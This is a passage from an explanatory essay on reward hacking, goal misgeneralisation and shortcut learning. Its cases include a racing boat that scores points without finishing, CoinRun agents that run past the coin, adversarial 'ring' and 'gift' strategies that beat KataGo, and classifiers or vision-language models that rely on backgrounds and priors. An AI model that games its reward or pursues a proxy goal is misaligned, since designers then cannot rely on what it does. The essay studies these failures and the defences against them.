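OpenAI suggested several ways to fix the boat's behaviour. One was to have the agent imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to complete the course. Another was to have people judge its behaviour, as they did for the backflipping robot. The most ambitious was to train on many games and infer a "common sense" reward, which might favour finishing because racing games usually do. OpenAI warned that this could go wrong too. If most racing games penalise driving off the road only slightly, the agent might give it too little weight in a setting with much higher stakes.

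Laidlaw and colleagues developed a compromise between imitating people and optimising a score. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it is correlated with the true reward in the behaviour they have in mind, such as normal driving. They therefore require only that the proxy and the true reward be correlated under that behaviour, the base policy. They count a result as reward hacking if the trained policy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition fits the boat well, because OpenAI's assumption about the score was reasonable for people racing but failed for a boat that stayed in the lagoon.

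Their repair is to maximise

$$J_{\text{proxy}} - \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

where $J_{\text{proxy}}$ is the policy's average proxy reward, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy, and $r$ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The last factor, $\chi^2$, measures how far the policy's mix of situations and actions departs from that of the base policy. With a correlation of 0.8, the penalty has a weight of $0.6\sigma$, and with a perfect correlation it disappears. A policy that scores higher than the base policy on this objective is guaranteed to earn more true reward too, provided that it does only things the base policy sometimes does.

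The penalty covers the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions, because small changes in action can lead to very different situations. Giving a patient slightly less insulin each time, for example, can leave their blood glucose far outside the healthy range. In the glucose task, penalising changes in action alone did not improve on the base policy. Penalising changes in both actions and situations raised the true reward from −72,600 to −47,600, close to the −43,400 that agents reached by training on the true reward. In traffic control, the same method raised the true reward from −2,280 to −1,150.

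These results use the penalty strength that worked best in each task, and a designer who can't measure the true reward would have trouble choosing it. The method also limits how much a learner can improve. On the pandemic task, it raised the true reward only from −12.26 to −11.17, when −2.65 was possible. A penalty for departing from human play would have counted against AlphaGo's move 37.

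## Game-playing programs that failed when the game changed slightly

OpenAI trained its boat-racing program on a score that was a poor measure of racing. A program trained on a sound objective can also fail, even if it plays very well, when somebody moves a paddle or a coin.

### Breakout with a higher paddle

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues used A3C, one of the best reinforcement learning methods of the time, to train neural networks to play the game. They then changed the layout and tested the networks without further training.

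One change raised the paddle by a few pixels. Another put a wall in the middle of the screen, so the player had to aim around it. In a third version, a group of bricks disappeared when the ball hit it and reappeared somewhere else. A fourth had no bricks, and the player had to keep three balls in play. In all four versions, the ball moved and bounced as before.

The team compared A3C with its own invention, the Schema Network. Some A3C networks received only the screen image, while others also received labels for the objects on it. The table gives average scores per game.

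| Version | A3C, screen only | A3C, screen and labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.33 |
| Higher paddle | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Moving target | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

An A3C network maps a picture directly to an action, so raising the paddle changes its input. A Schema Network learns small rules of cause and effect, each of which predicts a change or a reward from neighbouring objects and the player's action. To choose a move, it starts from a reward that looks reachable and works backwards to the actions that would produce it. A rule about a ball touching a paddle still holds when the paddle is a few pixels higher. For much the same reason, a person trying to get the paddle under the ball would hardly notice the change.

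The team didn't report A3C's score on the standard game, so these scores don't show how much its performance dropped. The A3C networks had also trained for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what Atari researchers commonly use, so some of the low scores may reflect weak play in general. Schema Networks rely on another program to pick out the objects.

In another of the team's tests, which is harder to explain away, the colour of a brick determined whether hitting it gained or lost a point. Bad bricks appeared at random among the good ones in training, but in the test the good bricks filled one half of the wall and the bad bricks the other. Both methods had trained until they stopped improving. Schema Networks averaged 5.77 points, compared with 1.55 for A3C with labels and −3.80 for A3C without them. Scores varied widely from game to game, but A3C showed no preference for the good half.

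### Lower scores on easier games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested many more games and measured scores before and after each change. They altered Atari games by overwriting parts of the game's memory as it ran. Most of their changes made the game easier or left its difficulty unchanged, because a lower score on a harder game might show only that the game was harder. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player. In Space Invaders, they moved the protective shields sideways by one or three pixels.

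Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of a single game. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 changed games, and the others did worse. About 130 people, not chosen for skill at video games, each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the changed version for 15. Their scores rose on the changed versions of 13 of the 15 games, but fell slightly on Bank Heist and noticeably on Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze.

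People always played the changed version last, so practice may explain some of their improvement, but it can't explain why the agents got worse. IMPALA still averaged higher than expert human players on the changed games because it had started so far ahead.

An agent can play Pong well for the wrong reason. The computer opponent always moves its paddle down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above. This makes the opponent's paddle a good guide to the ball's height, and earlier work had found that agents use it to position their own paddle. This is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but has no lasting connection with it. When the researchers made the opponent stand still after returning the ball, the agents played worse. The usual way of inspecting such an agent, mapping the parts of the screen that influenced it, would not have revealed the problem,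 because the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that was watching the ball.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels. Colour changes hardly affected them, and one kind, built from decision trees, lost less than 30% of its score on 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to the gameplay still hurt their performance badly. Knowing which objects are on the screen therefore seems to explain only part of the robustness of Schema Networks, which also learned how objects affect each other.

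### The coin at the end of every level

An agent that can no longer use its shortcut usually plays badly, but the CoinRun agents played as skillfully as before while heading to the wrong place.

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the character starts at the far left of a level and has to jump over obstacles and avoid enemies to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns reward, and touching an obstacle kills the character. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents could handle levels they had not seen, so a program generates as many different levels as a researcher wants.

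In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels, giving it a reward of 10 for reaching the coin. It learned to finish them reliably. The researchers then put the coin at a random place in each level. The agent still jumped the gaps and dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

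Counting coins makes this agent look much better than it is. In a later experiment with the same game, *CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where it had been moved. But an agent that treated the coin as invisible still got it 55.50% of the time, because the coin was often in its way. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

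This is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skill but appears to pursue a different goal. Langosco and colleagues contrast it with capability failure, where the agent gets stuck or acts at random. Capability failures can cause accidents, but an agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about much worse outcomes.

Their formal version asks what best explains the agent's behaviour. Let $\tau$ be a record of what the agent did in the new situation. One model, $p_{\text{agt}}$, gives the probability of that record if the agent was pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals. The other, $p_{\text{dev}}$, gives its probability if the agent was following a fixed rule from observations to actions, averaged over possible rules. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and, on average,

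$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

The team checked this in a small grid. The calculation put the probability of pursuing a goal at 0.9999 for a policy that took the shortest path to the goal's old location, and at 0.07 for one that wandered at random whenever it was off its memorised route. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the diagnosis for CoinRun rests on watching the agent.

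### Why the reward favoured neither goal

In the training levels, the coin always lay at the right-hand end. An agent that reached the coin had reached the end, and one that reached the end had the coin. If $R_{\text{coin}}$ is a reward of 10 for the coin and $R_{\text{end}}$ is a reward of 10 for reaching the end, then for every policy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[R_{\text{coin}}] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[R_{\text{end}}]$$

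Training would have changed the network in the same way under either reward. Another 100,000 levels with the same coincidence would have made no difference. What the agent learned therefore depended on which goal was easier to learn. Running right is probably easier, because it doesn't require recognising a coin.

Now suppose that a fraction $p$ of the levels have the coin in a random place, and that an agent running right hits it by accident with probability $b$. If both agents otherwise survive every level, the one that seeks the coin earns on average

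$$10\,p\,(1-b)$$

more per level. With $p = 0.02$ and $b = 0.555$, the advantage is 0.09 points out of 10. That is tiny, but running right has no advantage in reward to set against it. Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that randomising it in more levels helped further.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over only the rightmost 20% of each level, which was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* tried a repair in which the agent continued learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any information about reward there. The agent came to seek the coin.

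The idea that the agent had learned to run right is a guess, since it could have been heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time.

One part of the agent chose actions, and a second part predicted future reward to guide the first during training. The second part predicted the most reward just before the wall, whether or not the image contained a coin. The first part didn't stop there, so the two had learned different substitutes for the coin.

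### Cheese, gems and keys

The same team found similar mistakes in other games. A simulated mouse that had trained with cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Varying the cheese's position around the corner during training didn't fix this until the region was quite large, so the 2% that worked so well in CoinRun is not enough for every game.

In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. It is hard to call this a mistake, because nothing in the training showed whether colour or shape mattered, and a person with the same experience could only guess.

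In one maze game, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so the agent needed only half of them, but it still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. The game displayed collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to collect those too.

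### Beating KataGo by playing badly

A Go program faces new positions in every game, so a weakness like the CoinRun agent's ought to be much harder to find. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for one in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. The amount of searching is measured in visits, the number of positions KataGo examines for a move.

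The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started with a random network and learned only from its own moves. When planning ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would play the way it did. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally the latest version with increasing amounts of search. Like any player, it could only place stones or pass.

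The first adversary exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. Under the computer rules KataGo used, an area doesn't count as territory if it contains an enemy stone, even one that can't survive. The adversary held one corner and left stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search.

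The team then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. But when the team searched for an opponent again, it found a much more serious weakness.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The new adversary first builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring, and the adversary captures the ring and wins. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

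The adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo playing without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, far more than it needs to beat the best humans. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games against the original version. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

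The adversary is nevertheless a terrible Go player. Amateurs beat it easily, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so the results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. An ordinary strength rating can't represent this because it places players on a single line.

### Winning with the ring by hand

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the ring without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits. Other players have since used rings against several more programs. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur.

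This is strong evidence that the weakness is general. If the adversary had merely memorised a sequence of moves that confused one network, a person could not have adapted it to other programs.

Ke Jie, one of the best players in the world, said in August 2026 that people can now beat the top programs by "playing dumb", even when they give the program nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his remarks and that he once had little confidence of beating AlphaGo with a three-stone advantage. He now believes he would have won if he had known the trick. That is speculation, though Wang and colleagues mention that a separate attack won 65% of its games against a replica of AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, at 800 visits.

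### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which a ring was forming. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* after KataGo had received more than twice as much of the new training. They also tested two other defences. In the first, KataGo and an adversary took turns training for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, then the adversary trained until it could beat the new KataGo or reached its computing limit. The second defence used a different kind of network. KataGo used a convolutional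 network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, and Wu had suggested that such a network might judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. The team therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

Every defence lost to a new opponent. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, and the other figures come from the paper.

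| Defence | New opponent's method | Visits used by the defender | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
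| Same network | Ring, adversary from outside the series | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In a new trick called the "gift", the adversary got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. Go forbids a move that would repeat an earlier position, and this rule then stopped KataGo from taking one stone back. KataGo had trained under the rule, and its network even receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

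The nine rounds produced a network that nearly always beat the adversaries it had trained against. With more search, at 4,096 visits, it lost only 4% of games to the outside adversary. But the final adversary, which trained with 26% as much computing as the network, still beat it often when the network searched sixteen times as much. The new rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these differences subtle and defend against all the rings about equally easily, but the network's defence against one ring didn't reliably carry over to the next.

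The transformer's defeat makes Wu's explanation less likely. Even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined the two kinds of network, and Tseng and colleagues describe the result as more robust to rings but still vulnerable. They now suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only itself may learn a way of judging groups that is good enough to beat its own style of play, and never face an opponent that would exploit it.

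KataGo's training site announced a very strong new network in April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that the project has since released transformer networks that misread complicated fights less often. Neither improvement is much evidence that KataGo is now safe against rings. The site calculates its ratings from games between KataGo networks, so a network can gain many points without learning to save a ring. Tseng and colleagues' transformer reached professional strength and still lost to rings.

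### What the programs had to do

One objection is that these programs did what they were trained to do. The CoinRun agent trained on levels where running right always worked, and it kept running right after the researchers changed the task. On this view, they were wrong to count that as a failure.

This seems correct for the yellow gem and half right for CoinRun. The CoinRun training levels gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin, but the designers rewarded only the coin and wanted an agent that would collect it. A person who saw a coin halfway along a level would at least suspect that it was worth something. The agent failed because the reward and levels together left out this background knowledge, which the designers took for granted.

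The reply is weaker for the Atari games, because a Pong agent's task is to return the ball, and that doesn't change when the opponent stands still. An engineer who bought such an agent because of its scores would reasonably expect it to handle an opponent that doesn't move.

Wang and colleagues changed neither the rules of Go nor the objective when they tested KataGo. Their adversary made legal moves, and KataGo still lost. Only the kind of position the adversary created was out of distribution, and playing Go means responding to whatever legal moves an opponent makes.

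### When wider training works

More varied training fixed the problem in CoinRun, but in Go it mostly replaced old weaknesses with new ones. The amount of variety doesn't explain the difference. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had already trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was at the end of every one. Placing the coin elsewhere in 2% of the levels made a large difference. Over nine rounds of training, the Go program played 18% of its games against an adversary, and it still lost to new adversaries.

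A better explanation is that the CoinRun researchers knew what to vary. The coin's position was a single feature, and a program could easily place the coin anywhere in a level. Nobody can list all the possible rings on a Go board, let alone undiscovered tricks like the gift. Wu could add only the positions that people and adversaries had already found.

The two fixes were also tested very differently. The repaired CoinRun agents had to handle coins in random places, whereas the repaired Go programs faced an opponent searching for their worst mistakes. KataGo would have passed a test on ordinary games even before it was repaired. The CoinRun fix might look less thorough if someone trained a program to design levels that defeat the agents.

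Some researchers build that kind of search into training or testing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, which chooses the environment and opponent together so that training concentrates on difficult combinations, and MADRID, which looks for situations in which a finished agent fails. MADRID needs no training of its own, so it should take less computing than training a new adversary for each agent. The amount of computing matters because, in Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. They suggest that if attacks took less computing to find, a program could train against many more of them, and there might eventually be no rings left to find. They also suggest letting the defender keep learning while it plays, so that an opponent could no longer practise against a frozen copy.

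## Image classifiers that relied on the background instead of the object

The CoinRun agent ran to the end of each level because the coin had always been there during training. An image classifier, a program that assigns a label such as "cow" to a picture, can learn to rely on a similar coincidence in its training photographs. This mistake is harder to notice because the classifier outputs only a label, and the label is usually right.

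### What a classifier can learn from grass

Most image classifiers are neural networks that give every possible label a probability. Training reduces their average error, usually

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where $N$ is the number of pictures and $p_i$ is the probability the network gave to the right label for picture $i$. With two equally likely labels, a network that knows nothing gives each a probability of 0.5 and has an average error of 0.69. The formula contains only the probability, not the part of the picture it came from, so training will use any feature that goes with the label.

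Suppose the training pictures show equal numbers of cows and camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A rule that uses only the ground is right 95% of the time. If it gives its answers a probability of 0.95, its average cross-entropy loss is 0.20, about 70% lower than the 0.69 it would get by giving both animals a probability of 0.5. On a beach, where every animal stands on sand, the rule labels them all camels, so it gets every cow wrong and is right 50% of the time on an equal mix.

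A classifier that also learns to recognise a cow's shape may still mistake a cow on sand for a camel. Suppose shape is a separate clue that indicates the right animal only 90% of the time on any ground, because some animals are far away or half hidden. In the training data, a cow's shape favours "cow" by 9 to 1, while sand favours "camel" by 19 to 1. A classifier that combines the two clues correctly gives a cow-shaped animal on sand odds of 9 to 19, or a 32% chance, of being a cow.

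| Clue | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on beaches |
|---|---|---|
| Ground only | 95% | 50% |
| Shape only | 90% | 90% |
| Both, combined correctly | 95% | 50% |

The combined classifier makes the best possible use of its training data, but it fails on beaches because the relation between animals and ground is different there.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives an example from ClarifAI, a commercial labelling service. The service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

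### Animals at unfamiliar camera sites

Beery and colleagues measured the problem with camera traps, because a few photographs can only illustrate it. Biologists leave these cameras in the wild, where heat or movement triggers them. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot.

The team trained a network to recognise 15 kinds of animal at 10 sites in the American Southwest. They tested it on pictures taken at the same sites on different days, and on pictures from nine new sites in the region. The table shows how often it chose the wrong animal.

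| Input | Error at known sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The mix of species was similar in both tests, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Cropping away most of the background more than halved the error, but the error was still more than twice as high at new sites as at known ones. The background therefore seems to be only part of the problem. Lighting and camera type also vary from site to site, and the cropped images still contain some background.

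Adding more pictures from the same sites helped little. When the team trained on all the available pictures instead of a quarter of them, accuracy on cropped pictures from new sites rose only from 80.6% to 83.4%. The team estimated that reaching a given error rate took about 500 examples of an animal for known sites and 10,000 for new ones.

Detecting an animal carried over to new sites much better than identifying its species. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) therefore used a general animal detector first, then trained a classifier on a smaller set of labelled pictures from the new region. This approach is sensible, but someone has to label pictures again for each region. *WildIng* (2026) uses the same Southwestern pictures and others from the Serengeti to study how a change of continent affects classifiers.

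### X-rays that identified the hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a similar problem in networks trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

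One network was trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. It scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Even the 0.931 was misleading. The same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones. It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones, so recognising the hospital helped a lot in predicting pneumonia. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861.

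A network that the team trained to recognise the hospital was right about more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because about 36 of the 49 regions in a typical NIH image were each enough for the network to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

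The team then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause. They put together five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
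|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better a network did on the first two hospitals, the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the individual scores in the last column are imprecise. But the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital as a clue.

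A hospital buys such a system for help with reading the lungs, and it already knows where the scans were taken. Using the location as evidence is arguably legitimate as long as pneumonia rates stay the same, since a doctor also expects more pneumonia in a ward full of very sick patients.

Training and using a network at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could always tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours. The researchers discovered this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

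Some clues are present at every hospital. Zech and colleagues point out that many X-rays of collapsed lungs in the NIH data also show the chest drain used to treat the condition. A network that learned to look for drains could miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

One fix is to train the network to ignore a known clue. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, did this with the direction the X-rays passed through the body. This direction can be a clue to pneumonia because technicians often X-ray the sickest patients in bed, from the front. The resulting classifier did better at outside hospitals than one with ordinary training. However, as with the coin in CoinRun, the designers had to know which coincidence to remove.

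### The tank detector that learned the weather

The best-known story about a shortcut in machine learning is probably untrue. In a common version, the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained the network on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it classified another 100 photographs perfectly. When the Pentagon tested it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. Somebody eventually noticed that the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

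*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces many versions of the story, which differ in almost every detail. In some, the photos with tanks were taken on sunny days. In others, the network learns to detect the time of day or a difference in how the film was developed. The date ranges from the 1960s to the Gulf War of 1991, and no version cites an original report.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told the story in a 1992 article and called it a "legend". Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* points out that Hubert Dreyfus used nearly the same words in a book that year but left out the warning that the story was a legend.

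The most likely origin of the tank story is a question from the audience at a talk. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, where someone described a network that detected tanks. Fredkin suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not mention anyone confirming this.

The talk may have been about a real system that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall built at Philco-Ford in the early 1960s to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. One processing step removed the overall brightness of the picture, so the system may not have been able to make the mistake in the story. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to make the final reports secret.

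Because some reports are secret, we can't rule out a failure of this kind, but a story with no source and so many incompatible versions is poor evidence for one. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also argues that the story exaggerates the danger of biased data. Modern networks usually train first on a large, varied set of photographs, and engineers often brighten or darken the pictures at random, so a network is unlikely to rely on brightness alone.

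This seems right about brightness but too optimistic about shortcuts in general. Zech and colleagues' networks also started from a large and varied collection, yet still used the hospital as a clue. Better-documented stories exist, including one in the same article about an older kind of classifier that recognised horses by the copyright marks on their photographs.

### Why ordinary tests miss shortcuts

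A shortcut can also come from the order of the examples. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved networks that had to learn which items were food and which were poison. Some networks scored well while ignoring what they saw. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by eating every other item. Shuffling the items removes this shortcut. A person might spot the pattern too, but would know that it doesn't hold outside the experiment.

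*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) offers a general account of why such rules survive testing. It sorts the rules a network could learn by how widely each one works. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which researchers call overfitting. A shortcut works on those new examples too and fails only on examples from a different source, where the intended rule still works.

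In the standard machine learning test, researchers set aside part of the collected data and check the network on it after training. This detects overfitting, but it can't distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. If someone set aside a tenth of the cow and camel pictures, the rule about the ground would score about 95% on those too. The tank network in the story passed the same kind of test before it reached the Pentagon. Geirhos and colleagues therefore want researchers to test networks routinely on data that differ from the training data.

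When several rules fit the data, the network's design and training influence which one it learns. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) also notes that networks tend to learn easy features when those are enough to classify the pictures correctly. Grass may be easier to learn than a cow because it often fills half the photograph and looks much the same everywhere, while a cow can face any direction or stand behind a fence.

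Animals and people use shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. They also compare shortcut learning to students who pass an exam by memorising. These examples are a good reason not to treat shortcuts as a defect peculiar to neural networks, and one could argue that the fault lies with the people who set the test. But people often notice when a shortcut has stopped working and can switch to a slower method. Experiments with altered pictures allow a direct comparison between people and networks.

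### Animals with an extra leg

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts pictures. Unlike the imaginary cow classifier, it has learned from a huge amount of text that dogs have four legs and birds have two. To test what happens when a picture contradicts this knowledge, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to add a leg to each of 91 animals, then asked five leading models to count the legs.

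The models had answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered animals, they were right 2.12% of the time, and 94% of their answers gave the usual number of legs. Their accuracy averaged 17.05% across seven kinds of picture, which also included a logo with an extra stripe and a chessboard with a missing piece. Asking them to double-check raised this average by less than 3 percentage points. When the researchers showed them the original and altered animals side by side, the models identified a difference in the number of legs 12% of the time.

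The models may have had the information they needed. A simple classifier trained on the output of the image-processing part of LLaVA-OneVision, a small model, could tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones with 95% accuracy. The full model scored 50% on the same task because it almost always answered "four". This resembles the cow on the beach, where the cow's shape pointed to the right answer but the sand had more influence on the output. Language models make a similar mistake on altered versions of well-known text puzzles.

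People also fall back on the usual number if they get only a glimpse. Volunteers who saw Vo and colleagues' pictures of altered animals for a fifth of a second counted correctly half the time. With two seconds, they were right 94% of the time. The groups were small, with 16 to 28 people each, but the result fits the idea that people take the same shortcut and then correct it when they have time to look. Longer reasoning helped the models less. On some questions, it raised their accuracy to about 40%, but accuracy declined as the reasoning got longer still.

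Later models have improved unevenly. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, averaged 30.72% on Vo and colleagues' seven kinds of picture but 4.76% on legs. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly on original pictures and 15.1% on altered ones. But it did better on the altered versions of industrial pictures, so the size of the problem depends greatly on the subject.

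*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, both from 2026, on 554 pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears or a car's wheels. The models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In about three quarters of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. They were wrong more often when parts were missing than when parts were added.

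An average near 50% is far better than 2%, but it isn't clear how much of the difference is progress. Vo and colleagues added a single leg, while some of the newer pictures have much larger changes, such as a giraffe with five heads.

Telling the models that some images had unrealistic counts raised their average to only 53.8%. Alzahrani and colleagues ran most of their tests with step-by-step reasoning turned off. They turned it on for four open models, which added about 4 percentage points, but not for GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5, which might have gained more.

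Companies have since released stronger models. On Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a general test updated in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 94.0% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 93.6%. These scores are weak evidence of how well the models would handle altered pictures, because Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on the normal pictures in *CounterCount* but 47.5% on the altered ones.

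The most promising fix is to make a model find each leg before it gives a number. In Vo and colleagues' tests, Moondream, a very small model that marks the position of every object it counts, counted the legs correctly on 74% of the altered animals. Molmo, a larger model, reached 90% when it pointed to the legs, but it often answered without pointing. Telling the five leading models to locate each leg first made almost no difference, so training a model to point seems to matter more than instructing it to.

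Tools for zooming and cropping have a similar limitation, because they can help only when the model uses them. OpenAI's o4-mini used them on only 30% of the questions. It answered about half of those correctly, compared with a quarter of all questions, though some of that gap may reflect which questions it used the tools on.

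## What people already know when they meet an unfamiliar game

The vision-language models had learned that dogs have four legs, which misled them when an image was edited to show a dog with five. Such knowledge usually helps, and the agents that circled in a lagoon or ran past a coin had none of it. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much it helps people by changing a game so that players couldn't use it.

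### The same game with different pictures

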